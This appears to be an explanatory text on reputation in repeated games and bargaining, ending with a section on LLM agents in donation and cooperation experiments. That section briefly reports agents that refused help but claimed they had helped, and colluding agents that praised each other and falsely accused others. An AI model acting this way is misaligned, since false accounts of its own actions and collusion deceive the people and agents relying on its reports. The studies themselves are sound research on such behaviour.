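A competitor enters only if it thinks a fight is at most 50% likely. Each time one enters and the chain fights, the estimate at least doubles. It can double nine times, to about 51%, but a tenth doubling would take it above 100%. So at most nine competitors enter, however many come along. In general, if opponents start with an estimate of μ, they can see the committed action after giving it a probability below z at most log μ / log z times.

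In the worst case, all nine fights come at the beginning. The chain then loses 1 in each of the first nine periods and earns 2 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an average of 0.16 per period. With 0.99 the guarantee is 1.74, and with 0.999 it is 1.97. Since the chain could always choose to fight everyone, no equilibrium can give it less than the guaranteed average.

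The argument works even if competitors think the chain could also be one of many other types. They only have to expect it to fight, and they may do so without being convinced that it is a committed fighter, because they think a rational chain would fight to protect its reputation.

Two features of the argument limit its use for cooperation. First, opponents have to see what the player does. A competitor who stays out learns nothing about the chain, but this doesn't hurt the chain, which wanted the competitor to stay out. A shopkeeper whom nobody trusts is worse off because she can't show that she is honest without customers. Levine and Fudenberg therefore weaken their result for games in which one side moves first. Second, the opponent's best reply must be something the player wants. In the donation game, a partner who will never play Ann again does best to refuse to donate, whatever Ann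 is committed to doing in that round, so her guaranteed payoff is 0.

A player can also behave in different ways and still get the guaranteed payoff. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2021) calculated how often a patient player must take the action the player wants to be known for. Suppose a sale brings a firm 1, careful work costs it 0.5 whether or not anyone buys, and customers buy only if they think careful work is at least as likely as careless work. The firm could secure about 0.5 per period by always being careful. By Li and Pei's formula, it can also earn 0.5 in an equilibrium where customers buy two thirds of the time and the firm is careful in only one third of all periods. Customers can therefore benefit much less from the firm's reputation than the firm does.

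### Almost any outcome has its irrational type

Ann and Ben cooperate in the ten-round game because Ben suspects that Ann is a tit-for-tat type. Suppose instead that each suspects the other of being a type who expects Ann to help in every round and Ben to help in three rounds out of four, and who refuses to help ever again if either of them departs from this. In a long enough game, two rational players will keep to this unequal arrangement until near the end, because neither wants to trigger the permanent refusal. If the suspected type instead expected Ben to help in every round and Ann in three out of four, the players would keep to that arrangement.

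Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this in general. By choosing the kind of irrationality that players might suspect in each other, a theorist can obtain nearly any outcome of an infinitely repeated game in a game with a known last round, even if the probability of irrationality is tiny. Cooperation is therefore possible in such games, which backward induction had ruled out, but it isn't the only reasonable prediction.

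Fudenberg and Maskin nevertheless thought the approach could be useful, because one can argue about which types are plausible. Tit-for-tat is plausible because it is simple and many people behave roughly that way. A player who insists on exactly three rounds out of four is less plausible.

Levine and Fudenberg's result avoids much of this problem, because adding more types to the list doesn't reduce what the patient player can secure. But it requires opponents who play only once, while Fudenberg and Maskin's players all stay for the whole game.

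### Why reputations fade

If everyone can see every act, one lapse reveals that a player isn't committed. But in 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, reputations are less safe in the long run when acts are harder to observe. If opponents see only noisy signs of what the player does, a rational player's false reputation eventually disappears.

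Suppose a restaurant's customers can't watch the cook, and 10% of meals are bad if she is careful and 60% if she is careless. The customers are 99% sure that she is a type who is always careful, and they think the alternative is a cook who is always careless. One bad meal then lowers their estimate only to about 94%, whereas it would lower an estimate of 50% to about 14%. A cook with an excellent reputation therefore loses little of it by being careless now and then, so a rational cook will sometimes be careless. But as she keeps doing this, the bad meals add up over the years until customers realize that she isn't the type who is always careful.

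This doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee. Wolitzky explains that a player's average payoff depends mostly on the early part of the game, because even a patient player gives the distant future little weight. A cook can do very well from her reputation overall and still lose it in the end, so the guarantee doesn't protect customers who arrive late.

Many old firms still have good reputations, so something must renew those reputations. Wolitzky describes two ways this could happen. One is that the player's type occasionally changes, for instance when a restaurant gets a new owner, so customers are never certain of it. Even a small chance of such a change restores most of the value of a reputation. The other is that customers know only the recent past. In one such model, customers trust a seller more the longer it has been since she last cheated them. Once her last offence has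 dropped out of the record, she cheats again, so her reputation keeps rising and falling.

### When both sides are patient

Unlike an opponent who plays only once, one who plays repeatedly needs to know how the player will treat him after he gives in, as well as what she will do now. He can't learn this from how she treats him while he resists. If he suspects that she will turn on him once he cooperates, no amount of consistent behavior beforehand will persuade him to cooperate.

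Two patient players who could each build a reputation can still fail to cooperate, even when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose each can choose *left* or *right*, and both get 1 if both choose *left* and nothing otherwise. Each also thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to *left*. Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997, in a result that Wolitzky reports, that if this chance is small and both players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing, even though it seems that either could get the pair to coordinate by choosing *left* a few times.

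Reputation works better if a player is much more patient than her opponent and he sees her actions with some noise. He can then see how she behaves in situations that arise only by accident. This can help her build a reputation, although noise also wears it away in the long run.

If the players want different things, each may try to outlast the other. Kreps and Wilson looked at a chain store that faces the same competitor repeatedly, when the competitor might also be a type that always enters. The game becomes a form of chicken. In each round, a chain that dislikes fighting and a competitor that dislikes being fought both choose at random between giving in and holding out. Both may lose money for a long time, even if each was almost certain at the start that the other was bluffing. Bargainers who might be obstinate can get into the same kind of standoff.

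### When nobody is immune to temptation

Commitment types are never tempted. This simplifies the mathematics but isn't very realistic, since even the most honest seller saves money by cutting corners. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies reputations in a model where every type of seller would gain by betraying a buyer's trust, and types differ only in how much they would gain.

In each period a new buyer decides whether to buy, and the seller then chooses between good and poor work. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from good work and loses 1 from poor work. The seller earns 1 from a sale, minus the cost of good work if she does it. This cost is either 0.2 or 0.6, and only the seller knows which.

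If buyers knew that her cost was 0.6, she could earn at most 0.4 per period. If she could somehow bind herself to doing good work exactly half the time, buyers would just be willing to buy and she would earn 0.7. Pei's result is that a very patient seller can get close to this second figure multiplied by

(1 − L) / (1 − L/2),

where L is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. Here L = 0.2, so the multiplier is about 0.89 and the high-cost seller can earn about 0.62. That is more than half as much again as she could earn if buyers knew her cost. A seller whose cost really is 0.2 can earn at most 0.8, exactly what she could get if buyers knew her cost, because there is no better type for her to imitate.

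The limit doesn't depend on how likely buyers think the low cost is, as long as they consider it possible. If L were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the high-cost seller could earn about 0.69, almost as much as if she could bind herself.

A high-cost seller in Pei's model can also cut corners, lose some of her reputation, and then rebuild it by working well. This is possible because, in the equilibria he constructs, even the low-cost seller sometimes does poor work, so poor work doesn't prove that a seller has high costs. Pei's model seems closer to ordinary business than one in which a single lapse destroys a seller's reputation.

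The model shows only the most a seller can earn. In other equilibria, nobody buys and she earns nothing. Pei points out that commitment types wouldn't rule out these equilibria either when the buyer moves first, because a seller without customers can't build a reputation.

### What people do in finite games

Andreoni and Miller tested the explanation of Kreps and colleagues in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether players could build a reputation by giving some the same partner for ten rounds and others a new partner every round. They also varied players' beliefs about their partners, for instance by telling some they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. Players' behavior strongly supported the theory.

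This is better evidence of reputation building than early cooperation and late defection alone. Many theories predict that pattern, including the theory that people are just slow to learn backward induction. A change in beliefs about the partner should particularly affect someone who is building a reputation.

The doubt in the model also has some basis in reality. About four in ten players in Mao and colleagues' experiment were stubborn cooperators. The match with the 0.4 in Ann and Ben's game is a coincidence, since the payoffs differed, but a probability of that size is plausible.

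A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), Caleb Cox and colleagues had one player move first in each round and the other respond. They showed first movers how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. This was meant to prevent reputation building, because a player known to have defected in late rounds can hardly pass for a tit-for-tat type. If cooperation depended on that pretence, first movers should have stopped trusting partners with bad records.

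Overall cooperation rose instead. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, as the theory predicts, but they didn't trust partners with uncooperative records any less. Ben's reasoning in the ten-round game would have led him to refuse such a partner from the start. Some people evidently give a known defector another chance, so uncertainty about a partner's type can't be the only reason people cooperate in games with a known end.

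## Stubborn demands in bargaining

When two people can create something worth 1 only by agreeing how to share it, both gain from a deal, but each gains more by holding out for a larger share. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if they take turns making offers, lose by waiting and know that both are rational, the only equilibrium is to agree at once, with the more patient person getting more.

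Rubinstein's answer depends on details that seem trivial. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 7* that the shares change if one side makes two offers in a row. They also depend on how fast each side can make a counteroffer. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally patient, but Ann needs one second to make a counteroffer and Ben needs two. A formula in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) then gives Ann two thirds. Rubinstein's model also predicts immediate agreement, which is hard to reconcile with strikes and long haggling over prices.

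In Abreu and Gul's model, neither bargainer is certain that the other is rational. Either might be obstinate, which means always demanding the same share, accepting any offer at least that good, and rejecting everything else. A rational bargainer can then gain by imitating an obstinate one.

### Why neither side offers a compromise

Ann names the share she wants, and Ben either accepts or names his own. If their demands add up to more than 1, they can keep talking as long as they like, but any deal loses value while they wait.

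If Ann offers to meet Ben halfway, he learns that she is rational, because an obstinate Ann would never do that, but she still doesn't know whether he is rational. Roger Myerson showed in a 1991 textbook that if Ben then keeps insisting on his demand, Ann's best course is to give in almost immediately. Ben therefore has no reason to settle for less, and offering a compromise gets Ann no more than conceding outright.

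Abreu and Gul prove that this holds on both sides whenever each can make offers frequently, in any order. The bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, and it no longer matters who needs two seconds to reply. The proof requires obstinate types who never accept less than they demand. If some people demanded 0.6 but would take a little less, Ben could make an offer that only they would accept, and the order of offers could matter again.

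### How long each side holds out

Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 0.6, and both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per year. Ann can concede now and get 0.4. Waiting reduces the value of that share to her by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per year, but if Ben concedes, she gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. She is indifferent between conceding and waiting if Ben concedes at a rate of 0.2 per year, because her expected gain from waiting is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per year. At that rate, Ben has about an 18% chance of conceding within a year.

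In general, if Ann demands a and Ben demands b, and Ann's discount rate is r, Ben's concession rate must be

r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1).

Swapping the players gives Ann's rate, which is also 0.2 here. Ann would wait if Ben were more likely than this to concede, and give in if he were less likely to. In equilibrium, both keep choosing at random between holding out and conceding, so neither can predict when the other will give in.

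Only rational players concede, so holding out is evidence of obstinacy. If Ben starts with a probability z of being obstinate and concedes at rate λ, Ann's estimate of that probability after he has held out for t years is z × e^(λt). With z = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, it rises to 27% after five years and 74% after ten, and reaches 100% after about eleven and a half. By then any rational player would have conceded. If both are still holding out, both are obstinate and will never agree. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

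Each rational player expects to earn 0.4, because conceding at once is one of their best replies and earns exactly that. An even split would give each of them 0.5. Half of these disputes end within about 1.7 years, but delay still uses up about a fifth of the value on average. A truly obstinate player expects slightly less than a rational one, 0.387, because they never concede.

Making obstinacy rarer doesn't help Ann and Ben. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, each would still expect to get 0.4, and the standoff could last up to 69 years instead of 11.5.

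### Why the weaker side may give in at once

Now suppose Ann has a 10% chance of being obstinate and Ben has a 1% chance. If both concede at a rate of 0.2 per year, her reputation reaches 100% after eleven and a half years and his takes twice as long.

That can't be an equilibrium. Once Ben was sure that Ann was obstinate, he would have no reason to wait, so if he were rational he would concede immediately. Ann would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before then. But then Ben would have no reason to hold out in that last stretch. The two reputations must therefore reach 100% at the same time.

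Ben can catch up only if holding out at the very start is strong evidence that he is obstinate, so he must usually concede at that point. In equilibrium he concedes immediately with probability 0.9. If he doesn't, Ann's estimate that he is obstinate rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and they continue as equals. The 0.9 includes the chance that Ben is obstinate and won't concede, so if he is rational, he concedes immediately with the slightly higher probability of 0.909.

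A rational Ann now expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Ben still expects 0.4, as he did when their reputations were equal, so her advantage comes entirely from avoiding delay.

Demanding more weakens a player's bargaining position. If both reputations are again 0.1, but Ann demands 0.8 while Ben still demands 0.6, Ben would get only 0.2 by conceding. He therefore loses little by waiting, and Ann has to concede at a rate of only 0.05 to keep him indifferent, compared with 0.1 for Ben. Because she concedes more slowly, each year she holds out is weaker evidence that she is stubborn, and her reputation would take twice as long as his to reach 100%. She therefore has to give in at once with probability 0.68. She still expects 0.4, so the extra demand has gained her nothing, while Ben's expected payoff has risen to 0.47.

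Rational players choosing which obstinate type to imitate must also consider how many others are imitating each type. Suppose one person in ten is obstinate and half of the obstinate people demand 0.6. If every rational player also demanded 0.6, only 5.3% of the people making that demand would be obstinate. Imitating a type is less convincing when many others do it, so in equilibrium rational players may split among several equally profitable demands.

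### Why patience decides the shares when obstinacy is rare

Suppose Ben is less patient than Ann, with a discount rate of 0.2 to her 0.1. Both demand 0.6 and both are equally likely to be obstinate. Waiting costs Ben twice as much, so Ann has to concede twice as fast to keep him willing to wait, and her reputation grows twice as fast as his. He is the weaker side, and his weakness matters more as obstinacy becomes rarer:

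| Chance that each is obstinate | Chance that Ben concedes at once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% |

When obstinacy is rare, a reputation for it has a long way to grow, so a small difference in growth rates becomes decisive. To make up for his impatience, Ben would have to be far more likely than Ann to be obstinate. If Ann's chance of being obstinate were one in a million, his would have to be one in a thousand for them to start as equals.

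In the limit, the player who loses more from each year of waiting almost always gives in at once. This rule determines the shares. If Ann demands two thirds, Ben would get one third by conceding, so he loses 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067 for each year he waits. Any demand of his that conflicts with hers must exceed one third. Conceding to it would leave her less than two thirds, so she loses less than 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067 per year. Ben therefore loses more by waiting, and he gives in. By the same argument, Ben can secure one third by demanding it. Since these shares add up to 1, Ann gets two thirds and Ben gets one third.

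Abreu and Gul prove this in general. If obstinate types are rare on both sides and make a wide enough range of demands, rational players agree almost immediately and divide the surplus in shares inversely proportional to their discount rates. Rubinstein's model gives the same shares when both sides make frequent offers at the same rate, but Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on the timing of offers.

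This result depends on obstinacy becoming rare on both sides at a similar pace. If Ben's chance of being obstinate approaches zero but Ann's does not, a rational Ann can get the largest share that any of her possible obstinate types would demand. The earlier example, where each expected 0.4 however rare obstinacy was, is another exception. Ann and Ben were equally patient and the only obstinate demand was 0.6, so both lost exactly the same amount by waiting. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel had found in 1995 that delay persists in a symmetric case like this. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears unless there is such an exact tie.

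### Demands that bind the person who makes them

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types have fixed demands from the start, and it isn't obvious where those demands come from. Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994) lets both bargainers choose any opening demand. Each then has a known chance of becoming attached to that demand and unable to accept less. For example, a union leader who has promised her members a 6% raise may later find that she can't go back to them with 4%.

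Schelling's house buyer bound himself on purpose with a bet, whereas Kambe's bargainers only risk being bound and must weigh that risk when they choose what to demand. As the risk becomes small, they choose demands that are almost compatible and agree with little delay. If both are equally likely to become stubborn, they divide the surplus according to their patience, as in Abreu and Gul's model with many types. In the published version, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), a player has more bargaining power when she is more patient or more likely to become stubborn.

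There is some evidence that obstinate people exist. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) cites experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Some proposers keep demanding over 80% even after many rounds, although responders reject such demands often enough to make them unprofitable. The paper also cites a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, in which evolution doesn't eliminate obstinate types if being rational has even a tiny disadvantage, such as requiring more thought.

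### Hidden patience and deadlines

In Abreu and Gul's model, each side knows how patient the other is. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, suppose instead that Ben is either patient or impatient and Ann doesn't know which. If obstinate types are rare and always state their demands at the start, agreement is again almost immediate, but Ann gets only what she would get if she knew Ben was patient. For example, if her discount rate is 0.1 and his is either 0.05 or 0.2, she gets about a third, even if he is probably impatient. If she knew he was impatient, she would get two thirds.

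That result changes if some obstinate types wait before naming a demand. A patient Ben can then show that he is patient by staying silent for a while, because an impatient Ben would lose too much by waiting. Agreement is again substantially delayed, even when obstinate types are extremely rare. In many cases Ann also does much better than before, because her share now depends on how likely Ben is to be patient.

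Deadlines can make patience irrelevant. In Jack Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), bargainers who don't know exactly when time will run out imitate obstinate types and risk missing the deadline. This helps explain why so many real deals come just before a deadline. When obstinate types are rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If both people care only about their share and get nothing without a deal, they split equally, even if one is twice as patient as the other.

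### Ultimatums and arbitration

Disputes can also end in court, arbitration or war. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, model two parties who each privately know whether their claim is justified. A justified party never concedes and, whenever it gets the chance, issues an ultimatum to settle the dispute outside the negotiation. An unjustified party can concede, wait, or bluff by issuing the same ultimatum.

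A bluff can quickly make an unjustified party look justified, but when ultimatums are possible, not issuing one makes a party look less justified. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann's claim is justified, and that a justified Ann would have had a 50% chance of an opportunity to go to court in the first year. If she has issued no ultimatum by then, and an unjustified Ann would never have bluffed or conceded, his estimate falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. This effect works against the reputation Ann gains by holding out, which is why Ekmekci and Zhang find that access to a court can either help or hurt an unjustified party.

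When justified claims are very rare, agreement is again immediate and efficient. In the 2021 draft *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, the rate at which chances to issue an ultimatum arrive can determine the shares in place of a discount rate. If both sides get such chances often enough, a dispute may also continue indefinitely.

### Walking away

Bargainers can often leave and take what they can get elsewhere. Suppose Ann and Ben can each end the talks at any time, leaving each with one third. If each knew the other was rational, neither would use this option, because both could do better by agreeing. Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that the option to leave can still prevent wars of attrition.

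If Ann demands 0.7, Ben can get 0.3 by giving in or 0.33 by leaving, so he will never give in. A rational Ann therefore gains nothing by imitating someone who demands 0.7. Anyone who makes that demand must really be obstinate, so Ben should leave immediately. If 0.7 is the only obstinate demand anyone might make, two rational players agree at once.

The outside option protects people only from demands that would leave them with less than the option is worth. An option worth one third does not deter a demand of 0.6 from someone who seems obstinate, because conceding still earns 0.4.

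### What people do in experiments

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory experiment. Both papers have the main title *Bargaining and Reputation*. In the experiment, two players each claimed a share. If the claims were incompatible, the players entered a war of attrition, repeatedly choosing whether to insist on their claim or give in. In some sessions the experimenters added computer players that never gave in.

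As the theory predicts, people imitated the computers' demands, making high demands much more often when such computers were present. But they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts. Some instead claimed only a third at the start, which left room for an obstinate partner's demand. A player who wanted only to avoid conflict might do this, but Abreu and Gul's rational players have no reason to, since they can hold out first and concede later.

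Heggedal and colleagues tested whether outside options deter this imitation. In their experiment, 392 students in Norway and Denmark took turns proposing how to split an amount that shrank by 10% each round. At that rate, two players who knew each other to be rational would agree immediately, with the first proposer getting 53%. In some sessions, participants knew they had a one in four chance of facing a robot that always insisted on 70%. In some sessions, either side could leave, and each would then get a third of what remained.

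The table shows how many people opened by demanding more than two thirds, after three practice games.

| | Nobody could walk away | Either side could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots present** | about 45% | 13% |
| **No robots** | 11% | 10% |

When robots were present, the option to leave removed most of the imitation. Among pairs of human players, it also reduced the average delay from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Of these pairs, 63% agreed in the first round, at an average demand of 53%.

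The 13% who still demanded more than two thirds were probably obstinate, since others almost always responded to such demands by leaving. A similar share made these demands in the sessions without robots, so Heggedal and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 13% of their participants were naturally obstinate. Some may have been confused rather than stubborn, because in the sessions with neither robots nor an outside option, only half of those who opened with such a demand and reached the third round were still making one.

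The bottom row of the table is harder to reconcile with the theory. One in ten participants seems to have been obstinate even without robots, so when nobody could walk away, rational players should have imitated them, but hardly anyone did. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that players had no shared idea of what an obstinate person would demand, whereas the robots gave them one. In Abreu and Gul's model, everyone knows the probability of each obstinate type, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

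Another possibility is that people were ashamed to make greedy demands unless a robot might get the blame. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions in which players learned after each game whether their partner had been a robot. The share demanding 70% changed by less than one percentage point. But the researchers didn't measure players' beliefs directly, so their own explanation remains a plausible guess.

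The option to leave didn't make bargaining more efficient overall. When robots were present, pairs of human players still lost an average of 11% of the total, only 2 percentage points different from the loss when nobody could leave. Little was lost to delay, but people left too often, and many did so even when they were offered more than a third. Without robots, the average demand that made someone leave immediately was 61%, so the person leaving gave up 39% to take 33%.

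Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair shares, because leaving gave both players the same amount. Such a dislike also deters players from imitating more moderate demands. If a player would rather leave than accept 39%, the other player gains nothing by pretending to insist on 61%. But whenever someone really does insist on 61%, a third of the value is lost.

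## Reputation among AI agents

Companies are starting to let software agents buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of people who will never meet. Many of these agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a description of a situation and reply with a decision. Two LLM agents may deal with each other only once, which rules out tit-for-tat, but software can easily record what each one did. Researchers have therefore begun testing whether such agents help those who have helped others. The results depend heavily on which model runs the agents and on how the agents learn about each other's past.

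### Ten generations of donors

An early test, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had groups of 12 agents play a version of the donation game. Donors chose how much of their resources to give up, and recipients got twice that amount. No two agents met twice. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents survived each game, and six new ones read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations and used only one model.

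Over five runs per model, donations tended to grow among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose substantially in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop in a society that starts below some threshold of generosity, though five runs are too few to locate one.

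In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did it in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option.

Generous strategies may have spread for some reason other than earning more. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so each model may have drifted in its own direction whenever it rewrote a strategy. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that their design can't rule it out. The 2026 experiment addresses the problem by adding a condition without selection.

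### Public gossip

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the software gave every donor an accurate record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, asked whether agents could manage with gossip instead. Only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did, but the recipient then posts a message that everyone can read.

In their model, agents take turns giving and receiving, never meet the same partner twice, and have a discount factor γ. A donor who helps gives up c now. If this earns the donor help in the next round, that help is worth γb today. So when a refusal would mean getting nothing next time, helping pays if

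γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be at least one third, the same minimum as for tit-for-tat. Rational agents cannot cooperate if they know which round is the last, or if only the recipient ever learns what a donor did. Even with gossip, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to donate.

The researchers' proof for gossip has a gap. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients truthfully report what donors do, and donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing. If Ann refuses Dan because of his record, Dan reports her refusal, and everyone refuses her from then on. She would do better to help him, so the threat to punish Dan isn't credible and the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect. The punisher is again unjustly blamed. Simple standing solves this problem under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b, because agents can see from earlier messages that Dan deserved to be refused.

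Recipients in this model also have no reason to tell the truth, because their messages affect how others treat the donor but not how others treat them. They lose nothing by being honest, but even a small benefit from lying, such as harming a competitor, would make them lie.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models with γ = 0.99 and told each agent to care only about its own long-term payoff. Recipients chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message. The table shows how often donors helped in a game with no known end, averaged over five runs.

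| Model | Type, according to the researchers | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

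Gossip made a large difference for every model. The reasoning models never helped without it, as the theory predicts for selfish agents. With gossip, they helped about as often as the chat models, 85% of the time on average compared with 87%. The two types differed more in games with a known last round, where helping wasn't in an agent's own interest. There, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping.

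The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen with gossip exceed 20 percentage points, so each model's results must have varied widely between runs. The agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely, but the reported scores imply that each agent was a donor only four times. The instructions also included a reminder to donors that the recipient's message would stay visible to all future agents, which is a strong hint to think about reputation.

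### Defectors, liars and one-bit messages

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as they dealt with it and read about it. In a harder test, two colluding agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared what they read with their own experience and discounted the false accusations.

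In another variant, donors could describe their own behavior. The strongest reasoning models mostly helped and reported it honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, which reduced their payoffs in the long run.

The researchers also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Several models also did worse than with full messages even when everyone knew that 1 was positive and 0 was negative, possibly because a single digit usually can't explain that a refusal was deserved, as a sentence can. The test doesn't establish this, because it removed the tone along with the explanation.

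### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Gossip looks less promising as a general solution when reputation is tested against the alternatives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting LLM agents to cooperate, using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Agents running different models played against each other, and each was told to maximize its own points.

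The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

The researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The score measures earnings, so 0.5 doesn't mean that players cooperated half the time.

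| Mechanism | Average payoff | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | ±0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | ±0.14 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past games | 0.32 | ±0.14 |
| Reputation, also showing the past games of earlier partners | 0.23 | ±0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | ±0.08 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | ±0.04 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Both forms of reputation helped, but much less than the other mechanisms did.

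The two most successful mechanisms let players bind themselves. One is mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If the partner doesn't delegate, the player loses nothing by delegating.

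Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with 1.5. Cooperating now earns 2 instead of 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other defects, so cooperating is better either way.

Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group then voted on which proposal to use, so one good proposal was often enough for everybody. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator their group had chosen, which is the main reason mediation scored lower than contracts.

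The experiment gave mediation and contracts an advantage over reputation by guaranteeing that the mediator would follow its plan and that players would pay what they owed. Agents trading across borders may have nobody to enforce a contract, and indirect reciprocity is most useful in such cases.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if users switched to better-performing models. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, so it isn't known whether competition would make reputation work better.

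### Why more information made things worse

All six models earned less when they could see how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, even though this information should help an agent judge a refusal fairly. The average fell from 0.32 to 0.23, but the drop is smaller than the reported margins, so its size is uncertain. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was also lower when records were longer.

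Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly, or that the paper's format for the histories confused the agents. They also note that people tend to prefer simple records. When people in experiments did use context, it was usually easy to find.

A longer record may also make a decent agent look worse. An agent that cooperates 80% of the time has a 64% chance of a spotless record over two rounds, but only a 41% chance over four. If other agents treat any defection as a reason to defect, showing them more rounds will reduce cooperation. The tested models were quick to punish, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

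The agents were worse at rewarding good behavior. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, and they didn't mention reciprocity in their written reasoning when they had reputation information. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models evidently didn't use reputation as the theory assumes, so giving them more information about it was unlikely to help.

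Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, found that shortening the chain of information from three rounds to one made cooperation increase less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and erased the small gains of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their agents had ten generations to adapt to the information, and each population ran on a single model. A longer chain may be more useful to agents that have had time to settle on a shared way of interpreting it.

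### Why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues found that donors helped 60% to 100% of the time with gossip, while reputation in CoopEval recovered only a quarter to a third of the possible gains. The two studies had no models in common and differed in several other ways that could explain the gap.

The most important difference is probably which models the partners ran. In Zhu and colleagues' results, all the agents ran the same model, so they were likely to interpret a message in the same way. In CoopEval, agents met partners running five other models, some of which defected often. When agents rely on reputation, a few defectors can greatly reduce cooperation, because their victims may start to defect too and then look bad to everyone they meet.

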